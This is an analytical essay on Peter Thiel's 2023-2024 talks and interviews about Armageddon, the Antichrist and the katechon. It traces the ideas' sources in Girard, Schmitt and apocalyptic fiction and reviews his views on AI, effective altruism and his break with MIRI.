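# Peter Thiel on Armageddon and the Antichrist, 2023–2024

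## What did Thiel say in 2023 and 2024, and where did the ideas come from?

In talks and interviews in 2023 and 2024, Peter Thiel argued that humanity faces two dangers but worries only about the first. The first, which he calls Armageddon, is that humanity could destroy itself with its own technology. The second, which he calls the Antichrist, is a totalitarian world government that people could accept because they fear Armageddon. He says he wants neither and hopes for a narrow path between them. Thiel is a German-born American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook.

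Thiel gave his fullest statements in two long interviews in 2024. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in Miami for *Political Theology* (2024), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Peter Robinson interviewed him at Stanford University for two episodes produced by the Hoover Institution (2024), a think tank on the campus. Thiel uses biblical terms in both interviews and stretches the meaning of some of them considerably.

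### The biblical terms

"Armageddon" comes from Revelation 16:16, where demonic spirits gather the world's kings at a place of that name. Thiel leaves out the spirits and kings and uses the word to mean the destruction of civilisation by things people have built, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or autonomous weapons that run on AI.

"Antichrist" is harder to define. The word occurs only in the letters of John, where it means someone who denies that Jesus is the Christ. It has nothing to do with government there, and the writer says that many antichrists have already come. In *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, Jay Michaelson describes how readers later applied the name to wicked rulers elsewhere in the Bible. In Daniel 7 the prophet dreams of a beast with iron teeth that eats its victims and tramples what is left. In 2 Thessalonians 2 a "wicked one" sets himself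 above every object of worship and claims to be God. In Revelation 13 a beast rises from the sea and everyone in the world worships it, which is about as close as these passages come to describing a world state.

Robinson read these passages aloud in the Hoover Institution interview, and Thiel answered that one can take them seriously without taking them completely literally. He values Daniel for treating history as a sequence of kingdoms that happens only once and moves in a direction, whereas he reads the Greek historian Thucydides as describing a pattern that repeats whenever a rising power meets an established one. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons fit Daniel's view of history, since no earlier empire had them and nobody can unlearn how to make them.

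In the Hoover Institution's *Part II* (2024), Thiel defines the Antichrist loosely. It can be a recurring type of person (like Nero or Napoleon), a system or ideology (like communism), or one final dictator. All of them aim to rule the world, and the Antichrist also imitates Christ, so it looks "hyper Christian" until a late stage. A term this broad is useful for provoking conversation, but it is hard to say what would count as a mistaken use of it.

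"Katechon" is Greek for "that which restrains". In 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7, the writer tells his readers that they know what is holding the lawless one back, then says that "he" who restrains will continue until he is out of the way. The writer never identifies the restrainer. Early interpreters thought it was the Roman Empire. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century English cardinal whom Robinson quoted, thought it was the existing framework of society and government. Thiel applies the word to whatever has held off a world state in a given period.

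Thiel often returns to the phrase "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, which he calls the slogan of the Antichrist. Michaelson correctly objects that the verse doesn't mention the Antichrist. In it, people say "peace and safety" to reassure themselves just before destruction arrives. Thiel made the connection to the Antichrist himself, so anyone who finds it persuasive should do so on political grounds.

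### The talks

Thiel gave an early version in November 2022, at an academic freedom conference at Stanford, under the title "The End of the Future". Two months later he gave a very similar talk at the Oxford Union, the university's debating society. The pseudonymous blogger agoat4zazzie, in *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, watched both talks, disliked them and called the Oxford one a confusing remake. By this account, Thiel cited the biblical chapter and verse for "peace and security" at Stanford but only called it the Antichrist's slogan at Oxford. The Stanford talk also included a joke about flat iPhones and grandmothers eating cat food, and there was more about the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg at Oxford.

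Thiel's address to the Oxford Union on 16 January 2023 opened the Union's bicentenary year. He spoke on what he called "anti-anti-anti-anti-classical liberalism". In *Peter Thiel bashes “Greta and the autistic children’s crusade” at Oxford Union* (2023), the student newspaper Cherwell treated the address as a culture-war speech and reported that he blamed universities, environmentalism and the establishment for a stalled world. Jerry Bowyer, a sympathetic columnist who was listening, heard a Christian argument about the end times and described it in WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*.

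Thiel's series of negatives is easier to understand in Bowyer's account, which presents the speech as a chain of replies. Thiel started with the campus fights of the 1980s and 1990s over whether Stanford should teach Western civilisation, which he took as a sign that classical liberalism was in trouble in the humanities. He then answered the possible objection that the humanities hardly matter because the achievements are in science. Thiel said science had stalled too. Outside computing, he saw no fusion power or hypersonic flight, only a corrupt grant system that produces papers nobody can verify.

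He then gave the case for scientific stagnation. If industry is wrecking the planet and machines may one day kill everyone, perhaps slow progress is for the best, and perhaps the world needs the strongly policed global governance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described. Thiel finally replied that any authority strong enough to guarantee peace and safety on those terms is a bigger threat than the dangers it guards against. This led him back to open debate and classical liberalism, where he had begun.

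To explain why science stalled, Bowyer stresses government suppression and academic politics. agoat4zazzie picked out a different cause from the same speech, which is that people began to link technology with the end of the world in the 1960s and 1970s. Thiel's first example was the murderer Charles Manson, who had visions of the apocalypse and concluded that anything was allowed. Thiel also said that the inventors of the mRNA vaccines will never get a parade, because the same science makes people think of tampering with DNA.

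At Oxford in 2023, Thiel said that "perhaps we should fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*. The exact wording deserves a little caution, since the magazine mistakenly places a remark from the Miami conversation at Stanford. But the substance is reliable, because Bowyer paraphrases the same conclusion from Oxford. As the "perhaps" indicates, Thiel was floating the idea at that point.

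Later that year Thiel lectured in Paris. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver briefly describes the lecture in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025). According to Palaver, Thiel discussed the katechon alongside the French philosopher Pierre Manent's political criticism of René Girard, and said that the katechon alone is not enough.

The conversation with Cowen followed on 21 February 2024. Thiel said the usual list of existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) should also include a totalitarian world government, which he found "at least as scary as the others". On 8 May he spoke at the Cambridge Union. Robinson later recalled that Thiel said there that he would stay out of that year's politics. He and Robinson recorded both Hoover episodes on 8 October. Hoover released *Apocalypse Now?* (2024), on technology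 and the end times, on 18 November, and *Part II* (2024), on the Antichrist, on 6 December.

Thiel also tried out the material in private. According to UnHerd, he gave a set of four lectures at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin, modeled on four sermons about the Antichrist that Newman preached in the 1830s. Guests agreed not to discuss the lectures in public. Robinson had heard such a series by October 2024 and understood that Thiel was considering a book.

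### The stagnation thesis

Much of this depends on a claim Thiel had been making for years, that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. In his shorthand, the world of bits has moved quickly, while the world of atoms, which includes housing, transport and medicine, has not. Thiel, who was born in 1967, complains of being stuck in houses and offices that are decades old.

The evidence he gave in the Hoover Institution interview is mostly economic. He said millennials are having a harder time than their parents had at the same age. He also argued that if there are 100 times as many people with PhDs as in 1924, and science is advancing at the same speed as it did then, the average PhD contributes 99% less than in 1924. The arithmetic is correct, though both inputs are rough guesses. More importantly, the calculation assumes that science has not slowed down, so it supports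 the claim that each researcher gets less done, which is weaker than the claim that progress has stalled.

Thiel grants that a slowdown would have many causes. As a libertarian, he likes to blame regulation, and says that if the government had regulated video games the way it regulates drugs, everyone would still be playing Pong. He also mentions bad schools and Cowen's idea that earlier generations made the easy discoveries. But he has come to stress fear. He says science and technology were a "trap that humanity was building for itself", and that people sensed this and slowed down.

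This is plausible for nuclear power, but Thiel offers no way to distinguish the effect of fear from the effects of regulation or harder problems. Computing also doesn't fit as well, because it kept advancing and produced AI, which he lists among the apocalyptic technologies. He could answer that computers frightened almost nobody until recently. Robinson recalled him making a similar remark, that Facebook had ten years of good press while AI went from good to bad in about a month.

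Thiel's tone shifted between Oxford and Hoover. At Oxford, Cherwell reported, he called stagnation the greatest crisis of the time. At Hoover, he conceded to Robinson that going slowly may have been better than "racing towards Armageddon", and that a world with flying cars might have blown itself up by now. Kennedy successfully faced down Khrushchev in 1962, but Thiel wondered whether that would have worked every time. This concession to the people who wanted to slow things down makes his later argument more interesting than a plain complaint about Luddites.

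### Girard and the violence of human beings

René Girard, who died in 2015, taught French literature at Stanford, where Thiel studied and became his friend. His central idea is that people copy one another's desires, so they end up wanting the same things and fighting over them. The community then restores peace by uniting against a scapegoat. Girard read the Bible as telling this story from the victim's side, and he thought that once people can see the scapegoat is innocent, this way of keeping the peace begins to fail.

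His view of the apocalypse follows from this. He thought humans are as violent as ever, but have lost the sacred limits that used to hold them and get better weapons every generation. On this view, humans cause the destruction, not God, and Thiel told Robinson that the prophecies are "just a prediction of what humans are likely to do". Girard used to say that atheists and fundamentalists disagree about whether God exists but agree that violence is one of God's attributes. The question of God's existence mattered less to him than this shared belief, which he thought was the real mistake.

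Thiel particularly likes one of Girard's stories, which he also told to Cowen. In the story, Catholic priests used to preach on the end times during Advent, the weeks before Christmas, but the Church stopped after 1945 because people now needed to hear that the bomb had nothing to do with Armageddon. Thiel adds no evidence of his own, so it is best to treat the story as an illustration of his point that talk of the apocalypse died away just as an apocalypse became physically possible. Thiel says that in 1780 a liberal theologian could recommend apocalyptic literature as a lesson in the madness of crowds or, failing that, for amusement.

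A reader can accept this part without believing in prophecy, since it depends only on a low opinion of human nature and the belief that human weapons are very destructive. Girard also wrote of an Antichrist who boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised, which is close to Thiel's idea of an Antichrist who looks like a great humanitarian. Thiel's dread of political unity comes from a different source.

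### Schmitt, and where Palaver parts from Thiel

Carl Schmitt was a German legal theorist who became known in the 1920s and allied himself with the Nazis in 1933. He held that politics rests on the division between friends and enemies. Palaver explains that Schmitt wanted a world of several large blocs under imperial powers because he identified a single universal order with the Antichrist. Schmitt saw the Christian empire as the historical power that had held off the Antichrist. He wrote in his private notebook that belief in such a restraining power, the katechon, was the only way he could find meaning in history as a Christian.

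Douglas Farrow says in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the theologian Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* dates their first meeting to the early 1990s, which fits Palaver's recollection that he came across the katechon while working on Schmitt at Stanford in 1991 and 1992. Palaver gave a paper on it to a conference of Girard scholars in 1994, and Girard, who had taught Thiel, took the subject up afterwards. Experimental Theology's *The Antichrist and the Katechon* (2025) points out that Girard cites Palaver at the end of *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning*.

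Thiel accepts some of Schmitt's ideas and rejects others, so Michaelson oversimplifies when he writes that Palaver was extremely critical of them and that Thiel has embraced them. Thiel told Cowen that Schmitt's entanglement with the Nazis showed very bad judgment. He also objected to the theory, using an argument from Girard that a village can unite by accusing an old woman of witchcraft only while it believes the accusation. Schmitt explained openly that politics works by choosing enemies, and Thiel suspects that saying so helped to break the mechanism. But Thiel shares Schmitt's fear of a unified world, and he finds Schmitt useful for understanding the Reagan coalition, in which the millionaire, the general and the priest had little in common except an enemy in communism.

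Palaver credits Thiel with seeing how easily a katechon can turn into an Antichrist, which he says Schmitt did not see, but he thinks Thiel still expects too much of the katechon. Palaver distinguishes the sacred, the order that communities create through scapegoating, from the holy, which comes from a nonviolent God. The katechon belongs to the sacred because it restrains violence with violence. Palaver even argues that Paul did not write 2 Thessalonians, which relies heavily on a reading of a disputed text. Scholars disagree about the letter's date, and Palaver thinks it falls outside Paul's own theology whichever date is right.

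Palaver and Thiel disagree about what to do, whoever wrote the letter. Palaver wants nations to give up some of their sovereignty and live together without a central world state, and he thinks the world's drift towards rival empires is the more pressing danger. He also holds that it is mainly people who renounce violence who delay the worst, as Girard says in a sentence of the French edition of *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning* that the English translation leaves out. Thiel instead keeps looking for a statesman. Palaver calls this his "Constantinian temptation", after the emperor who joined the Church to Roman power, and traces it to a 2007 essay in which Thiel asked what a Christian statesman should do after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thiel more or less admitted to it in the Hoover Institution interview, where he said that Mother Teresa was a greater saint than Constantine but that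 part of him still preferred the Christianity of Constantine.

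## How does the argument run from Armageddon to the Antichrist?

Thiel never sets his argument out as a list, but it comes down to five claims:

1. Since 1945, people have been able to destroy the world.
2. The secular remedy for this is a world government.
3. A world government would itself be a catastrophe, and a permanent one.
4. People would accept it anyway if they were afraid enough.
5. Because almost nobody fears a world government, it deserves more worry than the dangers everyone already talks about.

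Thiel is much surer of some of these steps than of others. He supports the first two with history, but he describes much of his case against a world state as intuition and calls the claim about fear his "speculative thesis". When Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler what he would measure to tell whether the West was muddling through, Thiel said he didn't think the question was really empirical and settled on "somewhat analytic". He therefore offers no forecast that anyone could check, and the argument has to be convincing step by step.

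### From the bomb to world government

In the first Hoover Institution interview, Thiel said that the world used to seem too big to destroy. The Napoleonic Wars were very violent and the First World War was worse, but neither reached the whole planet. Nuclear weapons changed that, and by the 1960s and 1970s there were thousands of them. Robinson quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in 2003 that humanity had no better than even odds of surviving the century. Thiel's argument requires only that the danger be real, which few people would dispute.

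Thiel's favourite example of the secular remedy is *One World or None*, a nine-minute film from 1946 that American atomic scientists helped to make. Robinson played a clip of it. In Thiel's summary for Cowen, either a one-world government gets the nuclear weapons or the whole world blows up. The film's makers wanted something milder, and called on nations to unite under the United Nations, abolish war and put atomic weapons under international control. That would be an enormous transfer of power, but it falls far short of a state that watches what everyone types. To connect the two, Thiel relies mostly on Bostrom's paper on dangerous technologies, which is much more explicit about policing.

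A member of the Miami audience asked why Bostrom and the communists both arrive at world government from such different premises. Thiel thought there was "a certain rationality to it". If one way of governing is best, it should apply everywhere, and a united world sounds more peaceful than a divided one. He said people hesitate only if they have deep concerns about human nature or whoever would be in charge. This is a fair account of the other side, and it shows how much of his own case depends on pessimism about people.

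### No check, no exit, no way back

In response to that pessimism, Robinson cited Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor. Robinson described Vermeule's view as being that very large government can be good if it follows Christian ethics and leaves each problem to the smallest unit that can solve it, a principle called subsidiarity. In the second Hoover Institution interview, Thiel answered with Lord Acton's maxim that absolute power corrupts absolutely. A world state would have nothing outside it, so nothing could check its power.

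He then gave a better reason, which is that a government that treats climate change or nuclear control as an absolute priority has to make the decisions at the top, and the city of Palo Alto won't get a say. This explains why a state founded to prevent catastrophe in particular would keep centralising, while Acton's maxim is only a general warning about power.

Thiel also makes a religious version of the argument. He contrasted enlightened rationality's belief in the wisdom of crowds with the biblical view that crowds are mad, and said that a world state would be the biggest crowd possible. He called this intuition close to the doctrine of original sin. Readers can accept the point about Palo Alto without accepting that doctrine.

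Thiel's "more prosaic" intuition is about tax. He wondered how high marginal rates would go in a state that nobody could leave. Robinson pointed out that a Californian can currently move to Texas or Florida and pay no state income tax. Without refuges like that, Thiel thought, rates would keep rising and the result would be "like East Germany with no escape". The mechanism is real, since governments do have to worry about people leaving, but it only explains high taxes, and he needs something more to get to totalitarianism.

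Permanence matters most here, because it would make a world state an existential risk rather than a temporary disaster. Thiel simply asserts it: "Once you get a totalitarian one-world government, you can't reverse it." One could argue that foreign armies and foreign competition have brought down many tyrannies, and that a world state would face neither, but he doesn't make that argument in either interview.

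### The plot hole

Thiel gets his claim about fear from two works of fiction. One is the story of the Antichrist by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Soloviev (also spelled Solovyov), which closes a set of dialogues on war, progress and the end of history. According to *W. S. Solowjow* (Ehlen, 2025), Soloviev finished the book around the turn of 1899–1900. The other is *Lord of the World* (1907), by Robert Hugh Benson, an English Catholic priest. Robinson dated the novel to 1905 and Thiel to 1908, but Benson dated his preface 1907.

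In both stories a charismatic man takes over the world, and Thiel complains that neither explains how. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember a word of, and people sell their souls for no apparent reason. Thiel calls this a "daemonium ex machina", a demon used to fill a hole in the plot. He thinks a novelist writing after 1945 could easily fill it by having the Antichrist talk about Armageddon all the time, frighten everyone and then offer to save them.

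This is the cleverest part of the argument, but it is a bit unfair to both books. According to the National Catholic Register's *Soloviev and His Tale of the Antichrist*, Freemasons in the European Council get Soloviev's Antichrist elected president of the United States of Europe. He promises peace, food and prosperity, and governments around the world join.

In a late scene of Soloviev's story, the Antichrist, now emperor, gives one of his more memorable speeches and wins over most of the world's Christian leaders with gifts. He restores the pope to Rome for the Catholics, funds a museum of Christian archaeology for the Orthodox, and gives the Protestants a biblical research institute with 1.5 million marks a year. The few who hold out ask him to confess Jesus Christ, and he can't. The scene closely fits Thiel's idea of an Antichrist who imitates Christianity, but here the emperor gets his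 way mostly through generosity rather than fear.

People already fear war in Benson's first chapter, as an Eastern empire prepares to invade Europe. A politician tells his wife, "It'll be Armageddon with a vengeance if it comes to war." Meanwhile a mysterious American, Julian Felsenburgh, travels through the East speaking to one crowd after another. He secures peace, and a grateful Europe makes him its president. Benson therefore described much of Thiel's mechanism, and even used the word "Armageddon", 38 years before Hiroshima.

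Benson didn't have a weapon that could end everything. Thiel can reasonably say that fear of such a weapon would persuade people to give up more than fear of invasion would. He makes a similar point about the phrase "peace and safety", which he thinks is much more useful to a ruler when the alternative is total destruction than it would have been in 1750.

Thiel also has some evidence from outside fiction. He told Cowen that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he would have been more inclined to expect chaotic terrorism all over the world. There was much less terrorism, and the United States instead got the Patriot Act and close monitoring of money flows. He complained that it is now hard to have an illegal Swiss bank account.

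His other example is Covid. He said at Hoover that the lockdowns and masks were the wrong protocol for a flu but roughly the right one for an engineered bioweapon, and he suspects that Anthony Fauci, the senior US health official, feared such a weapon. In Thiel's telling, fear led to more control in both cases. But the Covid example fits his theory badly, because his Antichrist constantly talks about the danger, whereas he says Fauci was too scared to talk about it at all.

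### Why worry more about the Antichrist?

Robinson compared the two dangers to Scylla and Charybdis, the monster and the whirlpool that Odysseus has to sail between. He said that everyone worries about Armageddon but not enough people worry about the Antichrist. Thiel said this seemed "obviously correct". His evidence was that newspapers use the word "Armageddon" freely, whereas anyone who mentions the Antichrist gets asked what planet they are from. He concluded that people play down the danger of a world state because they see such a state as the solution to the other dangers. If he had to choose, he would be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it".

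The argument is weakest where it treats neglect of the Antichrist as evidence of danger. People ignore many dangers because they are unlikely, so neglect matters only when there is some other reason to think a danger is serious. People who would laugh at "Antichrist" because it is a religious word may also be quite alarmed by "world dictatorship", so their reaction to the word doesn't show how much they worry about the danger itself. Thiel has a stronger argument when he says that fear of the other dangers pushes people towards a world state, because that would make a world state more likely as those fears grow.

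Thiel also appeals to the order of events in the Bible, where the Antichrist comes before Armageddon. The texts mostly support him. In 2 Thessalonians the lawless one has to appear before the end, and in Revelation the beast rises three chapters before the armies gather at Armageddon. Thiel suggests that perhaps the Antichrist comes first because people are more scared of Armageddon. He adds that the world state wouldn't work, because even under a "fantastic communist government" the AI might go out of control and people would get Armageddon anyway.

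If that is right, people would give up their freedom without getting the safety they were promised. That makes the world state look worse, but it also means that Thiel can say nobody could reverse it only in the sense that nothing better would come after it.

### Two bad options and a third way

Thiel thinks "one world or none" and "Antichrist or Armageddon" are the same question, asked in secular and religious language. He prefers the religious version, which he says "sounds crazier, but it's actually more hopeful", because of how listeners respond to it. "One world or none" seems to cover every possibility, and everyone picks one world because nobody wants the alternative. Nobody wants either the Antichrist or Armageddon, so the religious version makes people start looking for a third option.

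This is a good observation about slogans, but it doesn't show that a third way exists. A world state could still be necessary to prevent catastrophe, even under an uglier name.

His own third way starts with growth. He accepts that the new technologies are dangerous but thinks a society with no growth would be more dangerous still, because people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics would become nastier and more autocratic. He calls this an intuition too. It explains why he doesn't want to slow everything down, even though he suspects that slowing down may have kept people alive so far.

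Next comes a warier kind of globalisation. Thiel doesn't think the world can go back to having no trade or exchange of ideas, but he distrusts anyone who assumes that trade will take care of everything. His example is Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion*, a bestseller from 1910. Angell wrote that Britain going to war with Germany made as much sense as London invading Hertfordshire, the county next door. Four years later Britain and Germany were at war. (Angell's point was that such a war wouldn't pay, which is different from saying that it wouldn't happen.)

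Thiel's most concrete proposal in either interview is to have people who don't believe in free trade negotiate trade treaties, because, he argues, believers won't bother with the details. This might well produce better treaties, but it wouldn't do much about the threat of an engineered pathogen.

In Miami, Thiel said he would like a "libertarian world order of many nations", with people free to move between them and some transnational layer too weak to control them all. He admitted there were probably "some paradoxes" in this and said that too concrete a picture would be "really bad". This is consistent, since a detailed blueprint for the whole world is the kind of thing he fears. But it leaves open what the other nations should do when one of them lets a laboratory build something that could kill everybody.

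Beyond this, Thiel offers very little as a programme, and he hardly pretends otherwise. He mostly asks people to think and act. He rejects the Benedict Option, the writer Rod Dreher's proposal that Christians should withdraw from a society going the wrong way. Withdrawing may be good for their souls, he says, but it leaves politics to others and speeds up both disasters. When Robinson asked whether this meant supporting candidates who put America first, Thiel said that the first step was "to think about these things really hard". He believes that God will work everything out in the end, however badly people choose, but that their choices still matter a great deal.

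### What holds the Antichrist back

Thiel argues that fear has been pushing people towards a world state since 1945, and he uses the katechon, the unnamed restrainer of 2 Thessalonians, to explain why there isn't one yet. (Misspellings of the word in the Hoover transcripts include "Ketachon", "catacon" and "catacomb".) He finds it in the good aspects of the Roman Empire, in parts of the Catholic Church's political role, and in Metternich, the Austrian statesman who helped to restore the old order after Napoleon but also modernised it. He says each of these can work only temporarily.

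Thiel's most developed example is anti-communism from 1949 to 1989. He told Cowen that communism was the ideology of the Antichrist in the twentieth century, and that neither the United States alone nor "some libertarian debating society" could have stopped it. The anti-communism that did stop it, he said, was violent, hard to justify morally and "not really that Christian".

The fall of the Berlin Wall left the anti-communists without an enemy. Thiel says that under the first President Bush, anti-communism turned into the "new world order" instead of ending, and people who had only wanted to stop others from running the world began to run it themselves.

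From this he warns more generally that "there's always a risk that the katechon becomes the Antichrist." He is drawing on Girard, who thought that opponents grow to resemble each other. Thiel's ancient example is Claudius, the good emperor who restrained Nero. They were opposites, but both were Roman emperors.

He applies the same thought to the United States, which he calls a natural candidate for both roles. It led the resistance to communism, but it also has the military, financial and ideological power that a world state would need. He concludes that American presidential elections matter a great deal, and that elections for a president of Europe would not.

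The concession to Cowen weakens Thiel's position more than he seems to notice. He then said that the Antichrist might come to power by acting as a katechon, giving the example of Greta Thunberg presenting herself as the one who holds back climate change. But if restrainers can turn into the Antichrist, and the Antichrist can pose as a restrainer, then no one can use the concept to decide which side to support. Thiel ended up calling it "somewhat useful" and said he wouldn't put too much weight on it, which seems about right.

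### Theological objections

Michaelson's objection that the "peace and safety" slogan rests on a misreading of 1 Thessalonians 5:3 is stronger. The people in that verse are calm, whereas Thiel's Antichrist keeps everyone terrified. The verse recalls Jeremiah 6:14, where false prophets say "peace, peace" when there is no peace. On that reading, the people who warn about bombs and pathogens look more like Jeremiah, and the slogan better fits anyone who tells them to relax.

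Thiel has a possible reply, although he doesn't give it in these interviews. In his sequence, frightened people accept a world state, feel safe under it, and are then destroyed when it fails, which matches the order of the verse. He would still have to bring in the Antichrist from other passages.

The other main objection is that nobody should identify the katechon with a power in history. Christians have often tried to do so. The journalist Mattia Ferraresi (2025) notes that Martin Luther suggested the institutional Church, but says the Catholic Church came to condemn attempts to attach the idea to a political structure. The danger is that people who believe only a government holds back the Antichrist can excuse almost anything it does. Schmitt, for example, insisted that the katechon must take a concrete form, and by Ferraresi's account this led him to think that the Nazi regime, for all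 its evils, might be holding back something worse.

Thiel knows the objection. Guests at his Oxford lectures received T-shirts with the slogan "Don't immanentize the katechon", which roughly means "don't identify it with anything in this world". The slogan adapts the political philosopher Eric Voegelin's warning against trying to build heaven on earth. Thiel told Cowen much the same, that "you can't identify it with an institution", but he then named anti-communism as an example and gave dates for it.

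In 2025 Thiel told Ferraresi that anti-communism was only his "placeholder answer", and that a katechon is "purely defensive and hence somehow inadequate". This is a reasonable defence of the Cold War example, because anti-communism was a loose movement across many countries and nobody has to obey it now that it is over. What he said at Hoover about the United States is harder to defend, because the United States is an institution that still exists and has a very large army.

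## What did Thiel say about AI and the people who warn of it?

In 2024 Thiel said that AI was dangerous and that the people warning about it were winning the argument. He also said that he worried more about those people than about AI. These views are consistent if, as he believes, fear of a technology can lead to something worse than the technology itself. He has funded both AI companies and their critics, so his remarks about AI are more specific than most of his remarks about bombs or pathogens.

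### How important and how dangerous is AI?

In *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (2023), a February interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt, Thiel said AI was probably the biggest event in tech since the launch of the iPhone, but he doubted it would be a "complete world revolution". By October 2024 he rated it slightly higher. When Robinson asked in the first Hoover Institution interview whether AI felt like a turning point as important as 1945, Thiel ranked it "on par with the Internet in the late 90s". He thought ChatGPT had passed the Turing test, which requires a machine to convince people it is human, but he called talk of a godlike intelligence "futuristic transhumanist nonsense".

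On Conversations with Tyler in February 2024, Thiel told Tyler Cowen that people he had talked to expected AI to solve all the problems in the US Math Olympiad, a competition for school students, within three to five years. He expected AI to be much worse for "the math people than the word people". He thought Silicon Valley gave mathematical ability far too much prestige, and that medical schools used calculus to weed out people who might have made good surgeons. He used to think everyone should be tested on chess instead, until a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

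AI had advanced well beyond the American Olympiad before February 2027, the earliest date in the forecast. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for which the American Olympiad helps select the US team. By late 2026, AI had also solved problems that professional mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

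So the people Thiel had talked to were too cautious, and he was right that mathematicians had something to worry about, though that doesn't show that writers have done any better. His comparison with the internet now seems to understate AI's effect, at least on mathematics, because AI has found proofs, while the internet of the late 1990s only helped mathematicians send them to each other.

Autonomous weapons were the danger he described most concretely. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its human operator, so armies have good reason to put an AI on the drone and let it act alone. Thiel told Robinson that some of these systems become more like first-strike weapons, and he wondered what they would do to the "crazy arms race" between the United States and China. He had said much the same to the podcaster Joe Rogan that August. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a partial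 transcript with commentary, he grants that each step has a logic, "but there doesn't seem to be a good endgame."

Thiel also gave Rogan a reason to doubt that the AI race has to happen. Rogan had made the usual argument that America can't regulate AI because China will develop it at full speed. Thiel replied that the Chinese Communist Party is fanatical about control. If a technology had an 80% chance of strengthening its control and a 20% chance of weakening it, the party might decide that 20% was too much. He thought it had already reasoned this way about its big internet companies. Thiel said he didn't fully believe this, but it is a decent argument, and it goes against his interests, since the commentary describes him as a founding investor in OpenAI and a major investor in DeepMind.

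Thiel said in both interviews that effective altruists were winning. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most beneficial causes, including reducing the risk from AI. With Robinson, he judged the disagreement as a debate and described the effective altruists as arguing that AI has "a lot of dangerous corner cases" and that people should be really careful.

With Rogan, Thiel talked more about which story about AI would persuade the public. He didn't like the effective altruists, but he found the frightening story about AI "way more compelling" and thought Silicon Valley was doing a bad job of telling the average person what was in it for them. If the best story it could tell ended with humans going to the glue factory like old horses, he would probably want to become a Luddite too. When he talked about the effective altruists "winning", he never quite said whether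 he meant that they were right or only that they were persuasive. He did expect them to get their way, with governments regulating AI or even outlawing it.

### Centralisation, and who could stop AI

Thiel likes to say that if cryptocurrency is libertarian, AI is communist. He told Hewitt that AI gathers data in one place and helps whoever holds it monitor people, citing China, where he said the state watches everyone at all times. With Cowen he stressed business instead, saying that the returns to scale in AI are so large that a few companies could end up with most of the power. He complained that they might even save San Francisco, which he had hoped to be finished with.

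He was also wary of AI's effect on opinion. When someone in Miami asked whether a superintelligent AI could be a kind of god, Thiel said he was more interested in whether an AI under Chinese control would be good at convincing people that the party is God, or that the consensus is always true.

Thiel didn't think any of this was inevitable. In the late 1960s people expected one giant computer to run the planet, by the late 1990s they expected computers to set everyone free, and by the late 2010s they had moved back toward the first view. Cowen asked whether he would bet on open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify. Thiel was lukewarm, and pointed out that the free operating system Linux hadn't changed much for Microsoft.

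This worry complicates the rest of his argument, because if AI concentrates power, building it could bring a world state closer, just as stopping it could. Yet when another audience member asked whether AI would destroy humanity, Thiel said he was "much more worried about the humans trying to stop the AI". He reasoned that a force strong enough to stop AI is probably also strong enough to destroy the world.

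That argument is too quick, because preventing something takes a different kind of power from destroying the world, and inspectors who can close a reactor can't destroy a continent. The argument also depends on the claim that nobody could stop AI without something close to a world state. That is an open question, but Thiel mostly treats it as settled.

Thiel's support for AI doesn't depend on it being safe or even good for workers. He told the Miami audience that he would still favour it if someone convinced him that it would simply replace people, because he thinks the default without new technology is really bad. He also suggested that effective altruists were doing what the Chinese Communist Party wants by trying to stop large language models. This is guilt by association, and it fits poorly with his later suggestion to Rogan that China's caution might give everyone a chance to slow down.

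### The break with MIRI

Thiel was an early funder of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and others there wanted to make sure that a machine smarter than humans would be friendly to humans. Thiel also spoke at the first effective altruism summit in 2013. In January 2023, he told the Oxford Union how he had lost faith in these people. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes a transcript of the passage.

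Thiel said that around 2003, people already had misgivings about biotech, rockets and nuclear power, but the story about AI was still "generally positive utopian". The institute wanted to speed up AI while taking a little care. When he caught up with people there in 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI so hard, and it all reminded him of an "escapist Burning Man camp". He felt they had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, to something Luddite.

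He found his confirmation in an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky that announced a new "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI. Thiel read out the summary, which says that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem (roughly, how to make an AI reliably do what people want) "or even try very hard", and that the aim should now be to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Two months before that reading, at Stanford, Thiel had compared the strategy to handing out Kool-Aid at the People's Temple, the cult whose members died in a mass poisoning in 1978.

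The post appeared on 1 April and its title was partly a joke, but Yudkowsky's pessimism was sincere. The Kool-Aid comparison implies the opposite of what he advised. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by someone who found the slogan depressing, sums up his advice as maximising the log odds of humanity's survival, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of survival. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as going from 33% to 50%. The rule therefore gives people a reason to keep working on small improvements when the situation looks nearly hopeless.

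Thiel's dates are also a little off. MIRI started a new research push in 2017, two years after he sensed that the energy had gone, and later said the push had "largely failed".

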